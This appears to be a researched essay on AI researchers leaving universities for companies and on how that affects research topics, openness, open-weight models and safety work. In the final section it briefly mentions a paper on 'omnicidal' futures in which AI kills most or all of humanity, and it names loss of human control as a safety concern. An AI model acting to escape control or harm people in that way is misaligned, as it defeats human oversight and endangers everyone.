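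The scientists also chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, and several of them had searched microbial DNA for useful enzymes before. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. He says in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". If he is right, better models could increase demand for experienced biologists, at least for a while, because each biologist can direct far more searches than before.

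Anthropic could test this by giving the same agents and starting prompt to people with no background in the field. It could also repeat the search to see how often the agents find ART, and try an unrelated enzyme family to see whether the method depends on a well-chosen starting point. The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that Claude noticed an unusual pattern in data no person could have read in full, and that experts then recognised it as worth pursuing.

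### Who saw it first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had found the same enzymes in 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had not published the findings. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes, a non-profit biomedical research centre in San Francisco, told the New York Times that many in the field knew about such systems.

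Mestre had also been using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. A photo caption in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story, says his team had been sharing its research with the model. He worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later versions. He has not accused the company of deliberately taking his work, and told CNN he could not prove it had. Recul reports that he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and directed the search more, than the company's description implied.

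Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point doesn't conflict with Mestre's account, since his team had published nothing. By scientific convention, credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, even if someone else has earlier unpublished records.

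The other two points are harder for outsiders to check. Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on conversations if a user's settings permit, so its denial depends on what it did with the data rather than on a general ban. The two teams could also have found the same thing independently, as often happens, since both were studying the same family of enzymes, probably in many of the same public databases. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude picked out the repeats while reading the DNA directly, which would not require knowledge of Mestre's drafts.

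Dated drafts and files could show when Mestre's team found the repeats, and an outside auditor could check whether his conversations were in Claude's training data. Neither would reveal what Anthropic's scientists had heard from colleagues before they were hired. People in a small field talk at conferences and read each other's unpublished work, and they take that knowledge to any new employer.

The dispute is unusual because Anthropic sells research tools to the biologists it now competes with. A university scientist who tells a colleague at Genentech about an unpublished result knows that the colleague works for a possible rival, but may paste a draft into Claude much as they would open it in a word processor. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion by letting an independent body inspect how it separates its customers' data from its own research. Mestre has meanwhile stopped using Claude.

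## What AI researchers choose to study

Google DeepMind moved most of the AlphaFold team to other work within about a year, which a university could not have done to a tenured professor. Critics of the move to industry think that many such decisions, made by a few companies, have narrowed AI research. They believe researchers now concentrate on large models that learn from huge amounts of data, because companies can sell those, and neglect other methods and questions.

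The history of neural networks is a reason to keep unfashionable research alive. Researchers introduced many of the main ideas between the 1950s and the 1980s, but the ideas achieved little until the 2010s, when computers and data sets had grown large enough. But variety can be wasteful if people persist with methods that don't work. A fall in the diversity of topics is therefore not necessarily a loss, and establishing that diversity has fallen takes some care.

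### Measuring the diversity of topics

Analysts usually begin with a topic model, software that groups words that tend to appear in the same papers. One topic might include "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". The model estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic, and analysts add up these estimates across papers to find each topic's share of the field.

A common way to summarise those shares is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is a topic's share and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a field has three topics with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so H is about 1.03. If the shares become 80%, 15% and 5%, H falls to about 0.61. The maximum for three topics is 1.10, when all the shares are equal. Raising *e* to the power of H makes the result easier to interpret, because it gives the number of equally sized topics that would be just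 as diverse. That number is 2.8 for the first set of shares and 1.8 for the second.

Entropy doesn't reflect how different the topics are. A field split evenly between two kinds of neural network gets the same score as one split evenly between neural networks and formal logic. The Rao-Stirling index corrects for this by giving more weight to pairs of topics that rarely appear together. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics and doesn't depend on the size of each topic, so a method that only a handful of people study still counts.

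Entropy and the Rao-Stirling index also depend on each topic's share of papers rather than the number of papers. If a field grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000 while one topic's share falls from 20% to 5%, measured diversity may fall even though the number of papers on that topic has risen from 200 to 500.

### A field that stopped broadening

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) applied all three measures to AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication. Their data ran to August 2020, and their topic model found more than 550 usable topics. Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, as measured by entropy and the Rao-Stirling index. The pattern was broadly the same when they used a different topic model, a different definition of AI or an equal number of papers from each year, though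 diversity fell towards the end in some of these versions.

"Narrowing" is therefore a strong word for their main finding, that AI research stopped becoming broader. They also rescaled each measure to its own average and spread, so their graphs show when diversity changed but not whether the change was large enough to matter.

To compare companies with everyone else, the economists repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Papers with at least one company author were less diverse on every measure. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Among 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, companies had lower diversity in eight of nine comparisons that adjusted for the year and the number of papers, but the difference was clearly distinguishable from chance in only two. The economists report a stronger effect after also adjusting for each organisation.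 But whether an organisation is a company never changes, so that adjustment can't separate the effect of being a company from everything else about the organisation.

Some universities were also among the organisations with the narrowest research. Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were in this group with Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single institutions are imprecise. Smaller universities in other countries tended to do broader research.

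These data stop two years before ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks the 25 largest topics at each of five publication venues from 2017 to 2025, and finds that their ranking changed abruptly at all five after 2022. At one language-focused venue, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, previously the leading topic, had peaked around 2019. The number of papers on narrower tasks, such as correcting grammar or picking out names in a text, stayed low and stable while the venue grew.

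So researchers did not abandon those tasks, but few of the newcomers took them up. Part of the change may also come from how papers were classified, because a paper that uses a language model to translate could count under either topic. The analysis does not separate university papers from company papers, so it can't show whether companies caused the shift.

### People who take their topics with them

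Departures from universities could change what AI researchers study in three ways. Those who leave may take their topics with them. Those who stay may avoid questions that need a lot of compute, or they may copy companies' topics to get citations, funding or jobs. Copying would make university research more like company research, while the other two would usually make it less so, because universities would lose the people and projects most like those at companies.

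*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that academics who worked on deep learning were more likely than others to leave for industry. Their departure can make a university's research topics look more diverse. If a department has 50 people in deep learning, 30 in statistics and 20 in logic, and half the deep learning group leaves, the entropy of its topics, a measure of diversity, rises from 1.03 to 1.09, although the department has lost a quarter of its researchers and gained nothing. High diversity in university research is therefore not evidence that universities are doing well.

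The best evidence on how moving to industry reduces publication comes from Miserocchi and colleagues, who compared researchers who moved to one of six large technology companies with others who took tenure-track posts. Five years later, those who moved to companies were publishing 46% fewer AI papers, and 65% fewer papers in the rest of computer science, than the comparison group's record would predict. With falls of that size, a researcher who had been writing one AI paper and one other computer science paper a year would write 0.54 and 0.35, so AI's share of their papers would rise from 50% to 61%. Akcigit and colleagues, using payroll data, also found a 65% fall in papers, but their figure covers all moves to industry.

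The economists roughly estimate that 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers go unwritten or unpublished each year because researchers chose these companies over universities. The AI figure is less certain because people who joined the companies had been increasing their AI output unusually fast beforehand, and nobody knows whether they would have kept that up.

Within AI, publications fell most in computer vision and general AI, and least in language processing. At general AI conferences, each person published about 0.04 fewer papers per year, or one fewer every 25 years. Outside AI, publications fell most in databases, security, robotics and the study of how people use computers. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that fewer independent researchers will be left to check whether robots are safe in hospitals and factories. Their concern is reasonable, but they measured publications,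 not safety checks, and some of the missing research may have continued inside the companies.

### Less novel, or just more selective?

People who move may also change the kind of work they do. In the 2021 study, Jurowetzki and his colleagues matched researchers who moved with similar ones who stayed. The movers' citation ranking rose by about 5 points, then fell by 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the gain would disappear after about seven years. The study did not measure topics or novelty.

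The group's later paper, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, did measure novelty. It used data on 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021 and 143,000 researchers, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research on innovation. The longer people spent in industry, the less cited, novel and disruptive their work became. A paper is disruptive here if later authors cite it without also citing the older work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work.

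*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* seems to contradict this on two of the three points. Teams of only company researchers were more likely than academic teams to write highly cited and disruptive papers, and several times more likely to produce a model that set a new record. Academic teams, however, were several times more likely to write papers that combined ideas in unusual ways. These differences remained after adjusting for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

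Both results can be true, because one study follows the same people over time and the other compares different teams. Companies hire researchers who are already highly cited, whose papers could become less influential after the move and still be above average. Companies may also publish only their better results, which would raise the average without improving the research. Both studies found that research was more novel at universities.

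### Questions that need more compute than universities have

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) compiles the best-known figures on industry's share of papers and large models, as well as the 70% figure for new doctorates.

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
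| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

The share of papers has risen further since, and Miserocchi and colleagues put it at over 45%. The share of the largest models changed far more than this, probably because a very large model needs thousands of chips, while a paper may need only a good idea and a modest experiment. The United Nations University reports that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. "Notable" covers influential models of any size, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 96%, but it suggests universities have not recovered.

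Money explains much of the gap. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

Nobody appears to publish a regular count of the chips that universities own, so this comparison relies on individual purchases and announcements. In 2024 Princeton bought 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard for training large models, and the University of Texas at Austin announced a centre with 600. Meta planned to have 350,000 by the end of that year. The two universities' chips together equalled about a quarter of 1% of that number, and both universities were better equipped than most. Meanwhile, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that academics' demand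 for graphics chips on Canada's national research computing platform had increased 25-fold since 2013.

There is much less evidence that the shortage has changed what academics study. In Today in the Markets' *Risk of ‘industrial capture’ looms over AI revolution*, a reprint of a Financial Times article, Ahmed says that researchers have abandoned topics because they lacked compute. That is believable, particularly for anyone who wanted to study how a model's abilities change as it grows. Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, which quotes the same article, adds that academics who cannot rebuild a company's model struggle to check it for bias and other harms. Industry's 96% share shows that universities don't build the largest models, but not how many professors would have wanted to or what they did instead.

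A better test would compare the later papers of researchers who narrowly won a grant of computing time with those of researchers who narrowly missed one. If a lack of compute limits what academics study, the winners should move towards questions that need more of it. Public computing programmes already keep the application records this study would need.

### Copying what companies do

Academics have an incentive to work on the same topics as companies. In the data that Klinger and colleagues used, papers with a company author received an average of 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for other papers. Part of the difference comes from companies' preference for popular topics, but company papers still received about 2.1 times as many citations after adjusting for topic, year and number of institutions. A professor who switched to a company's topic could therefore expect to gain only part of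 the citation advantage.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined whether academics had adopted companies' interests and habits. It covered about 9,250 papers with published code from four areas of AI: computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Academics alone wrote almost 80% of them, companies alone wrote 5%, and mixed teams wrote the rest. Houssard used Shannon entropy to measure how varied each group's topics were. A larger group will usually cover more topics by chance, so he drew samples of equal size from each group 1,000 times and averaged the results.

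Academic papers covered a wider range of topics than company papers in all four areas and combined topics in less conventional ways. Papers by mixed teams resembled company papers. Houssard concludes that if academics and companies are converging, they are doing so through joint projects, while purely academic teams have kept their own interests.

This is fairly good evidence against widespread copying, but it doesn't show what happens in mixed teams. Houssard suggests that one company author is enough to shift a project towards industry's interests. It is at least as likely that companies seek out professors who already work on the topics they want. Comparing the same professor's papers with and without company co-authors would help distinguish these explanations. The sample is also unusual, since it includes only papers with code, and Houssard chose expert systems partly because research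 on them was declining.

Funding could have a similar effect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers acknowledging money from large technology companies are cited more, are more insular in what they cite, and rely more on recent work. This fits the idea that company money draws academics into a smaller group that cites its own work. But the study compares funded papers with other papers. It would have to follow the same researchers before and after they were funded to show that the money changed what they studied.

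Newer evidence from software engineering suggests that academics don't need a company partner to take up a popular topic. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) examined papers from the field's leading conference. Of the 1,007 papers in the main research track since language models became common, 372 were based on them, and 285 of those had no company author. Language models featured in 45% of the papers with a company author and 35% of those without. As the topic spread, the share of all papers with a company author fell slightly, from 20.5% to 19.3%.

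### Did one family of methods simply work?

Those software engineers may have been copying companies, or they may have taken up language models because the models were good at writing code. Either explanation could also apply to the whole field's shift to deep learning. If deep learning solved problems that other methods could not, researchers would have converged on it even if no professor had left a university.

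The timing partly supports this explanation. Topic diversity rose between 2012 and 2017, while companies were hiring more and more professors. Deep learning seems to have broadened the field at first, as people tried it on one problem after another. The topics that grew fastest, images and language, had plenty of data for it to learn from. Hiring may still have had a delayed effect, since professors who left in 2015 might have trained students in some other method if they had stayed, and those students would have been publishing by 2020.

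Klinger and colleagues also found no sign that individual organisations were becoming narrower, and most of their estimates show slight broadening. Organisations can each broaden without the whole field broadening if they all add the same topics. Either a method that works everywhere or imitation among organisations would produce this pattern.

The success of deep learning also depended on the graphics chips and data that companies had in abundance. Once deep learning began to work, companies invested in more of both, which improved it further. Other methods never received comparable investment, so the fact that they fell behind is only weak evidence that they were worse. Deep learning's success also would not explain why company papers cover health, law and ethics less than academic papers do, since deep learning can be used or studied in those areas too.

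Companies' published research is probably narrower than universities', and the field converged on deep learning and then on language models. There is much less evidence that researchers' departures caused this convergence. Klinger and colleagues say they did not test whether people change topics when they move. Researchers could use the departures that Miserocchi and colleagues or Gofman and Jin identified to track what the departments left behind went on to study. If departments that lost nobody converged just as quickly, the departures were not the main cause.

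### Where universities still lead

In the data up to 2020, academics devoted a larger share of their research than companies did to medical scans, healthcare, epidemics, and the legal and ethical effects of AI. They also did relatively more work on methods outside deep learning, including symbolic reasoning, statistical techniques, and algorithms modelled on evolution or swarms. Companies concentrated on language, vision, search, recommendations, advertising, and the hardware and software needed to run large models.

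*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar division in safety research. Companies tend to study problems that arise before release, such as how to test a model and get it to behave as intended, and pay less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. They do study some awkward subjects, though. Klinger and colleagues found that companies did relatively more work than academics on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

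Universities' lead in novelty also appears in language processing, the area where companies are strongest. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) analysed 17,783 conference papers and 25,305 US patents from 2000 to 2022. The researchers used software to identify the methods, tools, data sets and performance measures mentioned in each document and measure how far apart in meaning they were. A paper that applied a technique from an unrelated area to a familiar data set would score higher for novelty than one that combined two things researchers often use together. Academic work was more novel on average, especially in patents, while companies had an advantage in data sets. Working with a company made little difference to the novelty of academics' papers.

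An unusual combination isn't necessarily useful, and all of these data end before or around the release of ChatGPT. Since then, strong models have become much cheaper to use. A university group that could never train such a model can pay a small fee to query one, or download an open-weight model and examine or modify it. The 285 software engineering papers suggest that many academics have done so. Cheap access helps most with questions about what a finished model can do, where it fails, and how people such as doctors or teachers might use it.

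Explaining why a model behaves as it does often requires knowing how its developer trained it. UNU reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as the size of the training data for some of their largest systems. Academics can study fully documented open models instead, but what they learn may not apply to the most capable models.

Cheap access could also narrow research. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024) looked at 41.3 million papers, mostly from outside computer science. Scientists who used AI had more impact individually, but together they covered a smaller range of topics, plausibly because AI tools are most useful for questions that already have plenty of data, and people who adopt the tools end up studying those questions. If this also applies to AI research, a professor with access to a strong model could do more than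 before while the field's range continued to shrink. Repeating Klinger and colleagues' analysis on university papers written since 2023 would show whether that is happening.

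## What AI companies publish and what they withhold

Researchers outside a company can study its models only as closely as the company allows. In 2017 Google published the full design behind today's language models, but by 2023 OpenAI would not say how large its main model was. Critics link this secrecy to researchers leaving universities, because researchers publish far less after they join companies. But companies have also changed their own rules on publishing, and which cause matters more depends on what they have stopped releasing.

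### Four things that can be open

A company can release its results, its methods, its code and data, or a model's weights, which are the values it learned in training. Results show outsiders what a system can do. A description of the methods lets a well-funded group attempt its own version, as several did with AlphaFold 3. With the code and data, researchers can repeat the training, change one part of the process and see what difference it makes. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or modify the finished model, but can't tell what data it was trained on.

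Developers often call a model "open" when they have released only the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, and few models do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

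Companies that publish a model's weights can still restrict their use. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but a business that runs the model for customers needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million.

### From the transformer to GPT-4

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by eight researchers at Google, described the transformer in enough detail for others to build one. It gave the model's layer sizes and training settings, and reported that training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The researchers used public collections of translated sentences and released their code. OpenAI, a Google competitor, built its GPT models on the design. All eight researchers had left Google by 2023.

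OpenAI became more secretive in stages. In 2020 it published GPT-3's size and the mixture of texts it had used for training, but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives many test results but not the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. It cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding these details. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

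Sutskever had left the University of Toronto for Google ten years earlier, so his move can't explain the change.

Google DeepMind tightened its rules too. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed current and former employees, reported that staff had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. They said the company was especially reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper now.

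Delaying a paper by six months harms science much less than refusing to publish it, since the work still becomes public. But the delay can hurt a doctoral student who spends those months on a problem that DeepMind has already solved.

In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but withhold the weights. OpenAI and Google have released the weights of smaller models, gpt-oss and Gemma. Meta offers Muse Spark Open with a revenue condition like Kimi K3's. All four companies still publish model cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. Free Systems' *Model Cards* compares what these cards disclose from one generation to the next. Some models are available only to selected customers. In November OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber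 Model* (2026).

### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main AI models. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model (such as data, computing power and labour), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. A company earns a point for each question it answers publicly in enough detail. Seven companies reported on themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched for the information with help from an AI agent.

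| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | not scored in 2024 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | not scored in 2024 |
| xAI | 14 | not scored in 2024 |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. They added four that averaged about 22, while five from the previous year dropped out. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell only from 55 to 49. The questions also became harder. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were new.

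The average is therefore weak evidence that companies became much more secretive in a year. The differences between companies are more informative. Meta lost 29 points and Anthropic lost five on the same harder questions. At least one company, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, clearly disclosed less than before. It revealed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google and OpenAI, no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Google had published all of this information for the transformer. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also scored poorly on the index, despite releasing their models' weights.

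The scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, so they are a poor guide to late 2026. Two of the index's authors also had ties to model developers. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, leads Marin, a project that builds models in public. Marin has no score because the index covers only companies.

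### Proofs that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

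Readers can accept this result without trusting Anthropic, but understanding it is much harder. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish the original version. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later and would take less than three days at that speed.

A company can publish a result while withholding the model that produced it, as an October proof shows. An internal Anthropic model had refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, both university computer scientists, simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026). Other academics can now build on the proof, but they can't try the model on their own problems. A finished proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much computing power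 the successful one needed.

In September, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, warned that AI companies were treating famous mathematical problems as a contest, according to 量子位's *中科大少年班天才离职OpenAI，哈佛史上最年轻华人正教授，只待了5个月* (2026). They feared that answers would accumulate faster than people could understand them, organise them and pass them on.

The mathematician Timothy Nguyen replied that researchers can build on a checked proof even if no one understands it yet. Xi Yin, a Harvard physicist then working at OpenAI, endorsed his reply. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's work partly supports Nguyen, since specialists were able to simplify a machine's proof.

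Mathematical results are unusually easy for outsiders to verify, however. No program can confirm that a drug works or that a model is safe, so outsiders need the data, the methods or the model itself to check such claims. In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system, for example, outsiders could not check what Claude had been trained on.

### Marin and the argument about open weights

Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, is most concerned about the effect on open-weight models. According to 张, she argues that Western countries will become less able to compete with China in open models as leading researchers move to companies with closed ones. Koyejo, whose doctoral student built the open model Marin 32B, is an obvious example of such a researcher.

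Marin began at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which announced it in May 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The team publishes its code, data recipes and failed experiments while its models are still training. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters and began training in August 2026 on 11 Nvidia systems with 792 chips in total. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife set up a foundation that donated computing power for the run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the team published a prediction of the model's performance before the initial training was due to finish on 1 December. Outsiders can therefore compare the prediction with the result to check how well the team understands its methods.

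Marin has grown while professors have been leaving universities. It joined Open Athena, a non-profit laboratory, in 2025 and went from one full-time employee to ten in about a year (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Losing even two people would be serious for a team of that size. But some people who leave universities join it. Gonzalo Benegas, who builds models of DNA at Open Athena, told Bushwick (2026, *Meet Our Team*) that he wanted to work on larger models and liked sharing results immediately instead of waiting for peer review. The interview is promotional, but his career shows that researchers can leave a university without giving up open science.

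Marin's models are still well behind. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that Snowball, released in October, trails the best open-weight models of similar size by 9 to 15 months. He attributes the gap to a shortage of public data for reinforcement learning and to open-source tools less mature than the companies' own. Departures from universities may have contributed to the weakness in tools. The Linux Foundation notes that Berkeley laboratories with five-year horizons produced Spark and Ray, open-source systems for running large computations across many machines. A professor who may leave in two years is less likely to start such a project.

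On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its benchmark score. The best open-weight model that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

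Those figures can change with a single release, and Ergo had come out only two days earlier. *How far behind are open models?* also reports that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, so they may be further behind closed models than the figures show. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

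University departures probably explain little of the gap between China and the United States in open-weight models. Companies built all 18 of the key open-weight models that Lambert lists from February 2023 to August 2026. Of the ten released since the start of 2025, nine are Chinese and one is American, so China had pulled ahead before the departures of 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind closed models when it was released in July 2024, so American companies could evidently build competitive open-weight models when they chose to.

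Business strategy better explains why some companies release their models' weights and others withhold them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. An American lab with enough chips to serve its customers has more to gain from keeping its weights private. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term prospects of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

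American open models also depend on a few wealthy backers. According to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Huang had used Nvidia's money to support these models, so his departure from the company could weaken them.

Chayes's argument is more convincing for models released with their data and code. Non-profit and volunteer groups built most of the important models of this kind on Lambert's list, and they can't easily match company salaries. For models released with only their weights, where a professor goes matters more than the fact that they left. Someone who joins Amazon or Meta may help build the next American open-weight model, while someone who joins Anthropic will probably work on closed models.

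### Reasons for secrecy

Misuse is a good reason to withhold some models' weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them. The attacks depended on open code as well as open weights, because Firefox's developers had already published the fixes.

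A company with a model that can do this has grounds to delay releasing it or restrict it to vetted users. The same argument doesn't justify hiding how much electricity the training used or how much the company paid the people who labelled its data, both of which the transparency index covers.

Competition explains more of the secrecy. A rival that knows which experiments worked can skip the ones that failed. Companies also risk lawsuits if they reveal their training data, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. IBM's score of 95 shows a company can answer nearly all the index's questions and stay in business, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by disclosing.

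Universities aren't fully open in practice either. Houssard cites research from several fields which found that most of the code academics share is poorly maintained and often doesn't work. Academics' careers depend on papers, so they have little reason to maintain software after publishing. Well-maintained code from a company can be more useful to other researchers. But other researchers can inspect and repair a professor's broken code, which is impossible if a company has released nothing.

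### Departures or company policy?

No study has measured how much of the decline in openness comes from researchers moving to companies and how much from companies changing their policies. The split probably differs between papers and models.

Departures affect papers most. Akcigit and colleagues found that publications fell by 65% after researchers moved to industry. Their payroll data end in 2021, before OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details and DeepMind introduced its embargo, so the fall occurred even when companies were relatively open. Stricter rules have probably made the fall larger since.

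Company policy accounts for nearly all the secrecy about the most capable models. If every professor had stayed in academia, universities still could not have afforded to train GPT-4, and OpenAI could still have kept the model's size secret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes differences in transparency mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it. The lack of public code and training data is harder to attribute, because some would have come from university projects that ended when a professor left, and some from companies that used to release more.

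The two causes affect each other. In the 2010s a company that wanted to hire professors had good reason to let them publish, because someone who stopped publishing would have struggled to return to a university. Now that pay and computing power attract researchers anyway, companies can offer less freedom to publish and still recruit. Their rules also apply to all their employees, including those who never worked at a university. DeepMind could show how much its rules matter by releasing how many papers staff submitted for approval each year before and after the change, and how many it delayed or refused.

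## The case for joining a frontier lab to make AI safer

AI companies disclose so little about their best models that some researchers who worry about those models conclude they have to work on them inside the companies. Most of these researchers study AI safety, which covers accidents, misuse and the loss of human control. A large part of the field is alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. These researchers justify leaving a university by claiming that the move benefits the public, and higher pay is no evidence for that claim.

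Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who now helps lead Google DeepMind's safety work, said when she joined that she needed the data, compute and budget for frontier safety research, according to 爱范儿. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal. Minutes later, he told a press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). The year before, he had co-written a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. He considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks the best place for him to work on it is inside a machine learning lab, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

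The most detailed version of the argument is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The organisation, a non-profit that gives career advice, last revised this guidance substantially in August 2024. It recommends some safety jobs at frontier labs, warns against most other jobs there, and sums up its advice as "it's complicated". The full argument has four premises:

1. Companies will build very powerful models whether or not a particular researcher joins them.
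2. Important safety work requires access that only a company's staff have.
3. A careful researcher on the staff improves the safety work or the company's decisions.
4. These gains outweigh the help the researcher gives to the race between companies and the loss to the university.

### Would companies build the models anyway?

It is hard to dispute that one professor's refusal to join a frontier lab would do little to slow AI development. Even if a leading company shut down, competitors would soon match its released models, since the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed one. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, pointed out that even a lab that wants to act responsibly is under pressure from others that cut corners (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

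The premise is weaker for researchers as a group. If everyone stays because a competitor would otherwise get ahead, together they keep every competitor going. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said researchers at the labs reasoned this way.

Many insiders also think governments could change the pace. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Tsimerman welcomed the letter less than a week after announcing his move. He can consistently believe that a government could slow the race even though his own refusal to join a lab would not. But the premise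 that development will continue anyway then holds only if governments do not act, so a researcher who relies on it should not treat the speed of development as fixed.

### What outsiders can study

According to 80,000 Hours, a safety researcher inside a lab may have stronger models, more compute, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. People who write a company's safety procedures also get access to the staff and systems those procedures cover. These advantages matter more for some research than for others.

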